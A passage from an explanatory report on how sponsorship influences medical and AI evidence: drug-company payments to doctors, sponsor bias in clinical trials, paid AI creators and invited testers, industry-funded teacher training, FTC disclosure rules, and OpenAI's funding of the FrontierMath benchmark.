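The study's main weakness is that doctors with a paid peer were already increasing their use of the drug faster than others before the first fee. The model includes a group trend to account for this, and the researchers attribute the additional growth after the fee to the payment. But the group trend is a straight line, and doctors often take up a new drug slowly at first and then quickly. If the peers of paid doctors were about to speed up anyway, the model would wrongly count that increase as an effect of the fee. The stronger response among close colleagues makes this less likely, but only randomly assigning the fees could rule it out.

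### What one fee buys

Each quarter in which a doctor received a fee raised her own prescribing by 0.37 patients per quarter in the sample, or 6%. Each of her 62 peers prescribed the drug to 0.02 more patients, or about 2%. The change is tiny for any one peer, but the peers' combined increase is larger than her own.

The sample covers less than a fifth of American patients on these drugs, so Agha and Zeltzer multiply by 5.4 to estimate the total. They assume each patient brings the company $800 a quarter.

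| | Paid doctor | Her peers |
|---|---|---|
| Extra patients per doctor, in the sample | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| Number of doctors | 1 | 62 |
| Extra patients in the sample | 0.37 | 1.2 |
| Extra patients in the whole country | 2.0 | 6.6 |
| Extra revenue per quarter | $1,600 | $5,300 |

Together, the peers add more than three times as much as the paid doctor. If her fees for a quarter are about $3,000, her own prescriptions don't cover them that quarter, but hers and her peers' combined easily do. In the model, the increase lasts, so her own prescriptions could cover the fees within two quarters.

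The 95% confidence interval for the effect on each peer runs from about 0.008 to 0.032 patients, so the 62 peers together could add from about 0.5 to 2 patients in the sample.

Repeat prescriptions may also explain some of the spillover, but they cannot explain all of it. When a heart specialist starts a patient on Eliquis and the family doctor renews the prescription, the patient counts towards the family doctor's total. Only about a tenth of the increase among peers came from patients who had not taken a blood thinner in the previous year. But such patients are always a small share of the total, and their number rose by about 2%, similar to the rise among other patients. Doctors in the same practice as the paid doctor also prescribed more, even if they shared few or no patients with her.

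The paid doctor may have recommended the drug to her colleagues, or they may have noticed what she prescribed. The study cannot separate these explanations, but the effect was stronger among doctors who shared many patients, which suggests that observation matters.

Agha and Zeltzer used their model to estimate what doctors would have prescribed without any payments. By the end of 2016, Americans were spending $7.6 billion a year on the new blood thinners. Without payments, the figure would have been $6.2 billion. Payments therefore raised prescriptions by 23% over three years, and peer spillovers account for about a quarter of that increase. The share is no larger because fees, which have most of their effect through peers, are rare. The 1.8 million small payments, most of them for meals, had a big combined effect on the doctors who accepted them.

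The 23% figure holds only if nothing else would have changed. If a ban had stopped the payments, the companies might have cut prices or spent more on television advertising.

### Were the patients better off?

On balance, payments led doctors to treat more people with blood thinners, and the extra prescriptions did not come mainly at the expense of warfarin or rival new drugs. This could be good for patients, since only about half of those with atrial fibrillation who qualified for a blood thinner under the guidelines were getting one. But blood thinners can also cause dangerous bleeding, so whether the extra treatment helped depends on who received it.

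Agha and Zeltzer sorted patients with atrial fibrillation by a standard score for bleeding risk. Doctors who accepted a meal increased their prescribing of blood thinners by 1.7% among high-risk and low-risk patients alike, and fees raised the paid doctors' use of the promoted drug in both groups. If promotion had taught doctors to follow the guidelines more closely, they should have prescribed less to high-risk patients. The researchers conclude that payments increased prescriptions both to patients for whom the guidelines recommend treatment and to those for whom they advise against it.

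That conclusion is better supported for the doctors who were paid than for their peers. The peers clearly prescribed the promoted drug more to low-risk patients, but the estimated change for high-risk patients was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. A second score, which measures how much a patient stands to gain from treatment, also showed no sign that payments helped doctors choose the right patients.

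These results count against the claim that promotion teaches doctors whom to treat. They do not show whether patients were better or worse off overall, because the study did not measure strokes, serious bleeds or deaths. Treatment may still be the better choice for a patient at high risk of bleeding, who may also be at high risk of a stroke. Other patients may have needed a blood thinner for years and got one because a drug company had paid their doctor's colleague.

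### Why one institution's ban is not enough

If a medical practice forbade its doctors to take fees from drug companies, they could still be exposed to most of the influence of paid peers. A typical doctor in the study had about 20 peers, and on average only 43% of a doctor's peers belonged to the same practice. The ban would therefore cover eight or nine of a typical doctor's peers and leave eleven or twelve free to take fees. Agha and Zeltzer found no significant difference between the influence of paid peers inside and outside the practice. A university that barred its staff from taking AI companies' money would have the same problem if its staff followed paid promoters elsewhere.

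A ban still does some good, and part of the benefit goes to other institutions. When a well-connected heart specialist stops taking fees, the change also affects the patients of dozens of her colleagues, many of whom work at other practices. But her own practice loses the income, so it has less reason to adopt a ban. In a summary of their research, Agha and Zeltzer conclude that rules at individual hospitals will only partly reduce exposure, and that companies can reach unpaid doctors through paid colleagues unless limits apply everywhere.

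Public payment records have a similar gap. For any one of these drugs, only 0.3% of the doctors in the study had taken a fee, but 14% had a peer who had. A patient who looks up a doctor in that 14% will find any lunches the doctor accepted, but not the fees paid to the heart specialist whose example the doctor follows.

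## Drug trials paid for by the drug's maker

Sales representatives and paid speakers cite published clinical trials to support their claims, and drug companies pay for most of those trials too. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) cites estimates that industry funds about 70% of trials and that a late-stage trial costs $35 million on average. Doctors who accept no meals from drug companies still rely on this research, as do the regulators who approve new drugs.

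### How often sponsored trials favour the sponsor

Since the mid-1990s, researchers have compared the results of company-sponsored trials with those of other trials. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, brought together 75 papers making this comparison for drugs and medical devices in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017). The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

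Sponsored studies found the product effective 1.27 times as often as other studies, and their overall conclusions favoured it 1.34 times as often. If half of the other studies found the product effective, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. The conclusions of sponsored studies agreed less often with their own results. Only four papers compared findings on harms, too few to tell whether sponsorship made a difference.

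Cochrane's reviewers compared sponsored trials with others using the standard tools for judging a trial's quality. These cover, for instance, whether treatments were truly assigned at random, whether too many patients dropped out, and whether patients and staff were kept unaware of who was getting which treatment (blinding). Sponsored trials did better on blinding and about as well on everything else. The reviewers concluded that there is an industry bias that the standard tools do not explain, so a careful reader who relied on those tools would miss it.

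Their search ended in February 2015, and they rated the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-funded trials. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of those funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Both figures may be high partly because researchers cite successful trials more often.

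*Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reviewed animal experiments and found an exception, with larger benefits in the studies without industry money. Even so, 18 of 19 industry-supported studies drew conclusions in favour of the statin, compared with 21 of 28 others, though chance could account for that difference.

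None of these comparisons rules out selection: sponsored trials may succeed more often because companies test better drugs. A company that expects its drug to fail has little reason to spend $35 million on testing it.

### The same two drugs with different sponsors

Oostrom dealt with this problem by comparing trials of the same drugs. Wyeth, the company that offered Daniel Carlat lecture fees to promote Effexor, funded 14 trials of Effexor against Prozac, a rival's drug. Effexor did better in 12. It did better in only one of the three trials of the same two drugs that had different funding.

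She assembled 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, all of them randomised and double-blind. For the antidepressants, she counted the patients whose depression scores fell by at least half. When the maker of paroxetine sponsored a trial, an average of 47% of patients on the drug improved that much, compared with 31% on a placebo. In trials without the maker's involvement, the figures were 25% and 23%. The effect of sponsorship on paroxetine's apparent advantage was therefore

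*(47 − 31) − (25 − 23) = 14 percentage points*

Some pairs of drugs had very few trials, so the average across all pairs is more reliable. Sponsorship raised a drug's measured advantage by 0.17 standard deviations. Since the average advantage was 0.35, a drug looked about 49% more effective when its maker was involved. The effect rose to 83% when Oostrom compared only industry-funded trials, probably because each company's trials tended to favor its own drug.

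Companies tend to test their drugs earlier than other researchers do, and early results can be unusually good by luck. But the effect shrank by only 15% when she left out trials from before the drug's approval. Kush Dhody of Amarex Clinical Research, a research contractor, pointed out in Drug Discovery News that it is less clear how far the result applies outside psychiatry.

### What a sponsor can control

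The sponsor chooses what its drug is tested against. A drug can look good because its competitor is weak, or because a strong competitor is given at too low a dose. Oostrom found that companies test their drugs against worse competitors than other researchers do. Her 49% figure does not include this advantage, because it comes from trials that tested the same pairs of drugs.

A dispute over St John's wort, a herbal remedy, shows how much the choice of dose and patients can matter. In 1996 an analysis without industry sponsorship found that it worked better than a placebo for mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, then funded a trial that found it ineffective for major depression. The trial's researchers complained that earlier research had used inadequate doses of the standard antidepressants. Critics replied that Pfizer's patients were seriously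 depressed, and that even the herb's advocates did not expect it to help such people.

Among trials of the same pair, however, Oostrom found no sign that sponsors had picked more favourable doses, patients or trial lengths. Such choices explained about 4% of the sponsorship effect, although the margin of error runs as high as 45%. She could not measure some factors, such as how closely staff monitored the patients.

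Researchers can also choose which outcome to emphasise. A heart trial might record deaths, strokes, chest pain, blood pressure and much else. Suppose a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work on any one measure, and that the measures are unrelated. The chance that it appears to work on at least one of ten is

*1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%*

If the researchers then present that measure as the main one, readers will think that the drug passed its test. Decker and Ottaviani (2023), in *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, found a sign of such choices in trials conducted before a drug's approval. Among trials not registered in advance, the number of results jumped at the threshold for statistical significance, a pattern that chance would not produce.

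A sponsor that dislikes a result can leave it unpublished, much as an AI developer can leave out a poor benchmark score. In Oostrom's data, a good result raised the chance of publication much more for sponsored drugs than for others. She had results from 77 unpublished trials, and adding them reduced the sponsorship effect by 20%. But her data contained results for only 23% of 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010. If three trials were missing for every one in her data, including them all would reduce the effect by about 90%.

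That rough calculation assumes the hidden trials resemble the unpublished ones she found. But it could explain why the standard quality checks miss the bias, since they assess one trial at a time and cannot detect missing ones.

Finally, the sponsor often controls the data and helps to write the article. Of the 409 highly cited trials, 329 had at least one author from industry, and in 123 only industry analysts handled the statistics. Only five made their data available to others outright. Trials with an industry author favoured the sponsor in 91% of cases, compared with 79% for trials without one. When only industry analysts did the statistics, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

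### Study 329

One of the best-documented cases of a sponsor misreporting its own trial also involves paroxetine, sold in the US as Paxil. In Study 329, SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, tested the drug on 275 depressed adolescents. A 2001 article in a leading child psychiatry journal, with Martin Keller as first author, presented the drug as safe and effective for them.

*Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* uses documents from a lawsuit to describe how the article was written. A ghostwriter at a medical communications company wrote every draft from a summary of the trial's final report, and the named authors contributed little. The article credited her in small print with "editorial assistance". SmithKline Beecham then sent it to doctors who were prescribing paroxetine to adolescents, a use that regulators had not approved.

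In 2004 New York's attorney general sued GSK for consumer fraud, alleging that it had suppressed and misreported trial data. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* recounts how independent researchers later reanalysed the trial, Study 329. For 34% of the participants, they obtained the original forms on which staff had recorded what happened to each patient. They judged that some side effects were in the wrong category in the trial's records, such as suicidality recorded as "mood lability". They concluded that the trial had not shown paroxetine to be effective or safe in adolescents.

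Nobody could have discovered the miscategorised side effects by reading the article. Study 329 became known through lawsuits, so we can't use it to estimate how common such cases are.

### Registering trials before they start

The main remedy is to make researchers commit to a plan before they know the results. They enter the trial in a public registry and state its design, who can take part and which outcomes they will measure, including the primary outcome by which they will judge the treatment. Anyone can then check whether an article appeared and whether it reports the same primary outcome. A 1997 American law created the registry ClinicalTrials.gov, and in 2005 leading medical journals began to require registration before the first patient enrols.

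*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large heart trials of drugs and dietary supplements that the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), an American government agency, had funded since 1970. Researchers had registered all of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, before publishing them.

| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
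|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Benefit on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Harm | 1 | 1 |

Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some heart-related outcome other than their primary one. If the researchers had been free to choose their primary outcome after seeing the results, nearly half of the trials could have claimed success, which is close to the earlier rate. Choosing outcomes this way could therefore have produced the earlier success rate, though this does not prove that the earlier researchers did so.

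Other changes around 2000 could also explain the drop. Ordinary heart care improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to add any benefit. The NHLBI became directly involved in running nearly 80% of the trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Journals also tightened their reporting rules. Kaplan and Irvin accept that their study cannot show that registration caused the drop, but they reject some other explanations. For instance, they rule out tougher comparison treatments, because the later trials used placebos about as often as the earlier ones.

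The early and later trials also seem to differ in what they measured. Ten of the 17 early successes concerned measurements such as blood pressure, weight or the narrowing of an artery, while most later trials counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, which are harder to prevent. Even among trials that counted such events, about half of the early ones found a benefit, compared with one of the 21 later ones.

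A success rate of 8% is low even for large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that 33 of 120 very large trials across medicine, or 28%, significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. Heart trials in those years may have had problems that trials in other fields did not.

The study also provides little evidence about company control, because a public agency funded all the trials. At least 23 of the 25 later trials also had some industry money or free drugs, and nearly all of those still found no benefit. Oostrom's evidence is more direct. The effect of sponsorship on antidepressant and antipsychotic trials became significantly smaller after the journals' 2005 rule, and it was smaller in registered trials than in unregistered ones, though the second difference was less certain. Timing is a problem here too, because a law requiring researchers to report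 results followed in 2007 and attitudes to openness were also changing. Registration probably helps, but nobody has isolated the size of its effect.

### Results that never appear

Registration shows that a trial exists, but not what it found. The 2007 law therefore requires many sponsors and researchers to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of completing the trial. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates American medicines, estimates that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law have no posted results. On 30 March 2026 it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials, some of them publicly funded (FDA, 2026).

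The agency can fine those who do not comply. Between 2013 and spring 2026, it sent 232 preliminary warnings and eight formal notices but fined nobody, according to the law firm McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*. In October, it sent letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

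Companies seem to comply better when the regulator has asked for a particular study. RAPS (2026), a society for regulatory professionals, reports that when the FDA requested follow-up studies, companies completed them for nearly nine in ten of the drugs and published the great majority of the results.

The European Union has had a similar law since 2022, and early compliance is poor. Of the first 234 trials due to report, 116 did so on time, 20 did so late, and 98 made no real results public, according to *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law*. Bruckner, who led the study, founded TranspariMED, a group that campaigns for trial reporting. His team also found 47 supposed results documents that apparently nobody had checked and that left out the number of participants, some of the primary outcomes or both.

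The European Medicines Agency and its national partners listed the steps they were taking on missing results in *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026). These included email reminders, better monitoring and, by the end of 2026, public counts of the trials with results. National regulators can punish sponsors who break the law. Bruckner's team plans to send each of the 30 regulators a list of the unreported trials it oversees and ask when it will act.

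## Paid creators, invited testers and sponsored teacher training in AI

AI companies also pay people to recommend their products, and the largest reported fees far exceed what most doctors receive from drug companies. In February 2026, CNBC reported that Google and Microsoft had paid some online creators $400,000 to $600,000 each to promote AI tools over several months. A doctor who took fees for one of the new blood thinners received about $38,000 over three years.

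*Google and Microsoft Are Willing to Pay Content Creators Up to $600,000* (Shibu, 2026) summarises CNBC's report on the companies' deals with creators. These deals usually cover a series of posts or videos, mostly on sites where professionals and technology enthusiasts will see them. For shorter campaigns, many AI companies pay up to $100,000 a post. Some creators also get travel, event invitations and early access to tools.

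The highest figures come from "a person familiar with the deals", an anonymous source in the CNBC report. Plunkett quotes this source in a scathing commentary, *AI Is So Inherently Popular That Companies Are Paying Influencers*. Megan Lieu, a creator who posts about business, would not say how much she had earned from AI deals. She said that her biggest sponsorship so far was with Anthropic, and that her biggest contracts with any client, AI company or not, normally pay around $30,000.

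Creators appeal to AI companies because they can show uses for a product that is hard to explain in an ordinary advertisement. Fortune (2025) reports that Brandon Edelman, who has 1.7 million followers, filmed videos in Los Angeles with the team behind Microsoft's chatbot Copilot. He asked it about dating and travel, and whether he would still owe his credit card bills if he died, to which it answered yes. A clip like this shows viewers what they can ask a chatbot, but not how often its answers are right. Most of the videos went on Copilot's own TikTok account, which had only 176,000 followers, so Microsoft seems to have wanted Edelman's manner at least as much as his audience.

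Some creators refuse to promote AI for money. Jack Lepiarz, who has more than 7 million followers, turned down $20,000 to promote AI image tools because he thinks the technology will make it harder for ordinary people to earn a living. He said he would have turned down a larger sum too. If creators who dislike AI refuse these deals, sponsored posts will show more enthusiasm for AI than creators as a whole feel.

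In the summer of 2026, OpenAI also took a group of creators to a resort in New York's Hudson Valley for what it called a summer camp. *OpenAI wanted a feel-good influencer trip. It created a ‘comms disaster’ instead* (Sataua, 2026) describes ChatGPT workshops, beekeeping and farm-to-table dinners. Rooms at the resort can cost more than $2,000 a night, according to The Week's *OpenAI’s summer camp for influencers backfires*. The trip resembles the all-expenses-paid symposium after which doctors prescribed about three times as much of the host's drugs.

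Lieu, one of the guests, openly called the retreat a "brand trip". SAN's *OpenAI influencer retreat sparks debate over AI, sponsorships and ‘selling out’* reports that the top reply to her post joked about selling one's soul for two nights in a cabin. So at least some of her audience discounted what she said because they knew who was paying.

OpenAI kept working with creators despite the backlash. In September it hired Sam Yam, a co-founder of Patreon, a service through which fans pay creators, to lead a new division. Yam promised creators early access to new tools, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Brings in Patreon’s Founders to Build a Creator Business* (2026).

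### Do the posts win new users?

The marketing data firm HypeAuditor counted 61 sponsored Instagram posts carrying OpenAI's partner hashtags in June 2026, 122 in July and 141 in August, according to 24matins' *OpenAI mise sur les influenceurs pour promouvoir ChatGPT* (2026). These counts cover one platform and only the posts that creators labelled, and they don't show how many people took up ChatGPT because of a post.

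Spending figures also don't show whether promotion works. Shibu cites an estimate that generative AI platforms spent more than $1 billion on digital advertising in the United States in 2025, up 126% in a year. Companies presumably expect a return on that money, but they could be wrong.

The claim that creators change what their followers use therefore rests largely on an inference from medicine, where paying one doctor raised prescribing among her colleagues. The inference is reasonable, but the size of the effect may be very different. A patient can't easily find out whether another blood thinner would have suited her better, whereas someone who sees a chatbot on Instagram can try it that evening and drop it the next day. Followers also have weaker ties to a creator than doctors have to colleagues with whom they share patients, and in the blood-thinner study the closest colleagues responded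 most. But a creator may have a million followers, while a paid doctor had 62 peers, so even a tiny effect on each follower could pay for the campaign.

AI companies can partly measure how sponsoring creators affects sign-ups. If a company gives each creator a tracked link, it can count the people who sign up through it, much as drug companies compared prescriptions before and after a talk. That count would include people who would have signed up anyway and miss those who were persuaded by a creator but later went to the site without using the link. A better test would be to sponsor local creators in some randomly chosen cities and compare sign-ups there with those elsewhere.

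### What an invited tester gets

Many people who review new models take no fee from the companies that make them. The programmer Simon Willison, who writes a widely read blog about language models, gives an unusually full account of what he gets instead. He writes in *About me* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's Gemini team and Mistral are among the developers that often invite him to try products before release. He often has to sign a non-disclosure agreement or accept an embargo, a promise not to publish before a set time. The invitations often come with free credits for running the models and places at events.

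Companies sometimes pay for testers' travel or send them hardware. When Willison previewed a coding assistant at Microsoft's offices in 2025, Microsoft paid for his flight, hotel and some dinners. Nvidia sent him a small AI computer to review. The company set an embargo date but didn't ask for any say over the review, and Willison wrote that he wouldn't have agreed to that.

An embargo can make reviews better, because testers don't have to rush to publish before their rivals. It also lets their reviews all appear at launch, when almost nobody else has used the product. For the first few hours, readers who want an outside opinion have to rely on people the company chose.

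Testers also benefit, even without a fee. An early review brings readers, who can earn money for anyone who sells advertising or subscriptions. Willison has accepted weekly sponsors on his blog and newsletter since February 2026, though he says they have no influence on what he writes. Testers who want the next preview depend on the company's goodwill (access dependence), even if the company never mentions it. A reviewer who feels no pressure may still be invited because the company likes her reviews.

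### The five developers at the GPT-5 launch

Willison (2025) reports that OpenAI invited him and four other developers, Claire Vo, Theo Browne, Ben Hylak and Shawn Wang, to its headquarters about two weeks before it released GPT-5 in August 2025. They spent a couple of hours trying the new models while a professional crew filmed them, and the video appeared on YouTube on launch day. Willison had to sign a non-disclosure agreement and a release for the footage.

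OpenAI paid Willison for his time, which he lists as the one exception to his rule against taking money from makers of language models. Apart from the embargo, OpenAI did not ask for control over what he wrote afterwards. The session combined a small consulting job, a preview and an appearance in the company's marketing.

Early reviews were warm but included criticism. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Met With Mixed Reviews, Confusion in First Day* (2025) reports that Willison called GPT-5 his new favourite model but also merely "competent". A tester writing in Latent Space's *GPT-5 Hands-On* thought it was the closest anyone had come to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The tester also found it worse at writing than an older OpenAI model.

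The public liked GPT-5 much less. Developers complained of worse performance, and other users missed the older models it had replaced. Fortune (2025) reported that many people blamed the router, the software that decides which version of the model answers a question. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring back the older GPT-4o and to show users which model was answering them, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*.

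Browne praised GPT-5 so strongly that viewers accused him of shilling for OpenAI. He then made a second video, which Birchtree's *Don't learn the wrong lesson* describes as an apology that wasn't really one. Browne took back only part of his praise. He said that the released GPT-5 differed from the version he had tested, and that taking part in the launch had not affected his opinion.

Birchtree's author doubts the second claim. He thinks Browne honestly liked the model, and that early access and a part in OpenAI's marketing then strengthened the feeling without his noticing. The author recognises the same effect in himself, because he was far more excited recording a podcast in a special room at a conference than he would have been on an ordinary call. His explanation fits what psychologists have found about self-serving interpretation, but one man's change of opinion can't confirm it, and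 Browne may simply have tested a version that worked better.

If he did, the launch has a problem other than bias. The AI developer chooses the testers and decides which version they see, under what conditions and for how long, just as a drug company chooses the patients and the dose for its own trial. All five guests were software developers, and they could not have learned from a few hours of coding how upset other users would be at losing GPT-4o. One Reddit user wrote that the model had helped them through anxiety and depression.

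Browne was still an early tester a year later. In July 2026, the day before OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public, Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) collected the first opinions. Browne wrote that after losing access to the model, he "quickly started to go insane without it." Pietro Schirano, who runs the company MagicPath AI and had been testing the model for months, called it the best he had ever used. But the investor Matt Shumer found Anthropic's Fable "quite a bit better" on almost every task he tried. Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* also reported that people with early access were generally enthusiastic, though a reviewer at the media company Every still gave some assignments to Fable.

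Early access evidently does not win everyone's agreement. The larger problem for readers was that few other people could check the reviews, because OpenAI had limited access to the model at the request of the Trump administration. Axios noted that many of the most enthusiastic reviews came from OpenAI's own employees.

### Free AI training for teachers

Teachers who adopt AI early choose tools for their pupils as well as for themselves. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a union with 1.8 million members, announced a National Academy for AI Instruction, which offers teachers free training. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic pledged $23 million over five years, part of it for a training centre in New York City (Klein, 2025, *Microsoft, OpenAI Partner With AFT to Train Teachers on AI*).

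Microsoft's share is $12.5 million, OpenAI's is $10 million, including $2 million in technical resources, and Anthropic's is $500,000, according to Particle's *Teachers’ Union and Tech Giants Launch $23 Million AI Academy*. The academy aims to train 400,000 educators by 2030, Government Technology's *Tech Giants, AFT Launch National AI Training Academy for Educators* reports. If it does, the companies will have spent

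*$23,000,000 ÷ 400,000 = $57.50 per teacher*

That is roughly what the makers of Lipitor and Crestor spent in a single year on food for each heart specialist they courted.

The union argues that teachers need to understand AI to have a say in how schools use it. Its announcement describes a gap in structured, accessible training and speaks of putting "teachers in the driver's seat", according to THE Journal's *New National Academy for AI Instruction to Provide Free AI Training* (2025). Education International's *United States* (2025) quotes the AFT's president, Randi Weingarten, who sees both "tremendous promise" and "huge challenges" in AI and says educators must make sure that it serves students and society. Teachers who have never used a chatbot are badly placed to object to one, and their training needs funding.

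Dallas Weekly reports that critics question whether AI can improve teaching and learning at all. That question is hard to settle in a course that AI companies pay for, because training in how to use AI well assumes that teachers should use it. The companies gain when teachers learn to use AI, but sometimes the most useful lesson would be that a class is better off without it. Even if every lesson were accurate, the course could still favour its sponsors through what it left out.

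The companies' influence on the training depends largely on who controls the curriculum. Education International names the AFT and its New York affiliate as the academy's founders and the companies as their partners. This formally gives the unions the leading role, but it doesn't show who approves the lessons, which products teachers practise on, or who would have the final say in a disagreement. The arrangement would be safer if the unions alone could approve the lessons and the companies could not withdraw their money over what the academy taught.

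Having three rival sponsors probably makes the academy less likely to push any one chatbot. But all three sell AI, so their rivalry does not reduce any bias about how much AI belongs in a classroom, just as competition between statin brands did nothing to promote generics.

### When American rules require disclosure

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection regulator, explains in its *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) when people who recommend a product must disclose a tie to its seller. They must do so if the tie could affect how much weight people give the recommendation and a significant minority of the audience is unaware of it. The disclosure must be clear and conspicuous, and online it must be unavoidable.

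The Federal Trade Commission (2025) says endorsers may need to disclose free or discounted products, even if the company asks for nothing in return, as well as "early access to a product". A tester who praises a new model should therefore normally mention the preview, unless nearly all readers would expect it or it is too trivial to matter. Willison mentioned his preview access in his April 2026 review of GPT-5.5.

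The Guides work through examples, several of which closely resemble AI promotion:

- A woodworker who gets a free lathe and praises it in his videos should say that it was free. Free credits for running an AI model are a similar gift.
- A reviewer discloses that she got a 99-cent app for free but not that the developer also paid her $50. That is inadequate, and so would be a review that mentioned early access to a model but not a fee.
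- A tennis player with a contract to promote an eye clinic should disclose it when he praises the clinic on social media, even if the clinic did not pay for that particular post. A creator with a months-long AI deal is in the same position.
- An employee who praises her company's robots in an online forum should say where she works. The same goes for an AI company's staff if their readers don't know who employs them.

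A creator has to disclose what kind of tie she has to a company, but not the complete details. Her followers may learn that Microsoft paid her without learning whether it paid $3,000 or $600,000.

The FTC does not always accept disclosure as a remedy. A website that sells higher places in its product rankings is deceptive even if it discloses the payments, and so are reviews bought on condition that they are positive. However, a company may advertise a certifier's seal of approval without mentioning that it paid a reasonable fee for the assessment, because the FTC thinks consumers expect such fees. An AI developer that paid for a safety certificate might rely on the same exception, although the medical evidence suggests that who pays can matter a good deal.

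The Guides are not themselves law, as the law firm Haynes Boone notes in *5 Takeaways From the FTC's Updated Endorsement Guides*. They describe how the FTC interprets the law against deceptive advertising, so to act against a creator or a company, the FTC has to show that a particular promotion was deceptive. It can hold both liable. It also expects a company that hands out free products to monitor what recipients post and to tell them to disclose the gifts, so much of the everyday checking falls to the company that benefits from the praise.

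The Guides do not create a public register of payments like the one for American doctors, so an outsider who suspects an undisclosed deal has to look for other evidence, which is laborious. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (November 2026) followed shortened links in posts on X, many of which passed through a web address that it traced to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays creators for each click or sign-up. It concluded that more than 80 influencers had probably taken money to share articles about AI, most of which favoured the industry. Few of the posts disclosed any payment. Urban Legend declined to comment.

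Those posts argued about policy, such as whether to sell advanced chips to China, rather than reviewing products, so the FTC's advertising rules may not cover them. The investigators could find the posts only because each link recorded who had shared it. The same method would miss a creator who praises a chatbot after a free trip but doesn't include a link.

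## FrontierMath and Chatbot Arena: benchmarks with ties to the companies they rank

Someone who distrusts paid creators and invited testers can compare test scores instead. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results, and a leaderboard ranks AI models by their scores. People still have to pay for the test, decide who sees the questions and choose which results to publish, even though scores look more objective than reviews. AI developers have had a part in some of these decisions for both FrontierMath and Chatbot Arena, two of the best-known measures of AI ability.

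*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes how consumers rely on scores they see on leaderboards or in the news instead of testing models themselves. Investors also use scores to decide where to put their money, which gives developers another reason to aim for high scores. Companies quote them in press releases and regulatory filings, according to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026).

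Esposito and Zhang also explain why good benchmarks struggle to find independent funding. Writing hard questions requires scarce, expensive experts, while everyone who reads the scores benefits without paying. A private producer earns only part of what the test is worth to society, so it spends too little on quality. (Some of their data came from micro1, a company that operates in the market for such experts.) AI developers have plenty of money and want hard tests for their own models, so a benchmark maker that needs funds is likely to ask them.

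### Who paid for FrontierMath

The research institute Epoch AI introduced the math benchmark FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote its problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, and a typical problem takes an expert hours or days to solve. The investor Nat Friedman had funded a pilot. Epoch then approached several possible funders and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which provided money and technical expertise.

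Epoch did not disclose OpenAI's role at the launch because their agreement required OpenAI's permission. Epoch asked for it before the launch but received it only shortly before 20 December, when OpenAI announced its new model o3. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*, OpenAI said that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems, while most rival models scored around 2%. Epoch updated its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support, but did not yet explain who owned the problems or who could see them.

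In January 2025, after public criticism, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions. The exception was a set of 50 problems, still unfinished, for which OpenAI would receive only the questions. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, so OpenAI could not suppress a bad score. But Epoch needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else, which gave OpenAI an advantage over its rivals.

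Many of the mathematicians had not known that an AI company was paying for their work, even though the contract allowed Epoch to tell them. Epoch admitted that it should have informed them more systematically and openly. The omission mattered because a mathematician willing to write problems for an independent test might refuse to write them for a developer.

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to tell the public without being asked. This did not satisfy the economist Romer, who wrote in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that he had wanted to see how o3 did on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen. The planned set of 50 would not allow that, because OpenAI would have the questions and could hire mathematicians to work out the answers.

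### Did access help OpenAI's models?

OpenAI's access to the FrontierMath problems does not prove that it misused them. Epoch's staff said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and OpenAI said it had not used them to guide the development of o3. Outsiders cannot check either statement. A developer could also benefit without training on the problems, by testing many versions of a model on them and releasing the one that scored best.

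The released o3 scored only about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. A smaller model, o3-mini, showed a similar gap, scoring 32% in OpenAI's test and 11% in Epoch's, according to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have given o3-mini better supporting software or more computing time, or that the two tests might have used different problems, but said it lacked full insight into OpenAI's methods.

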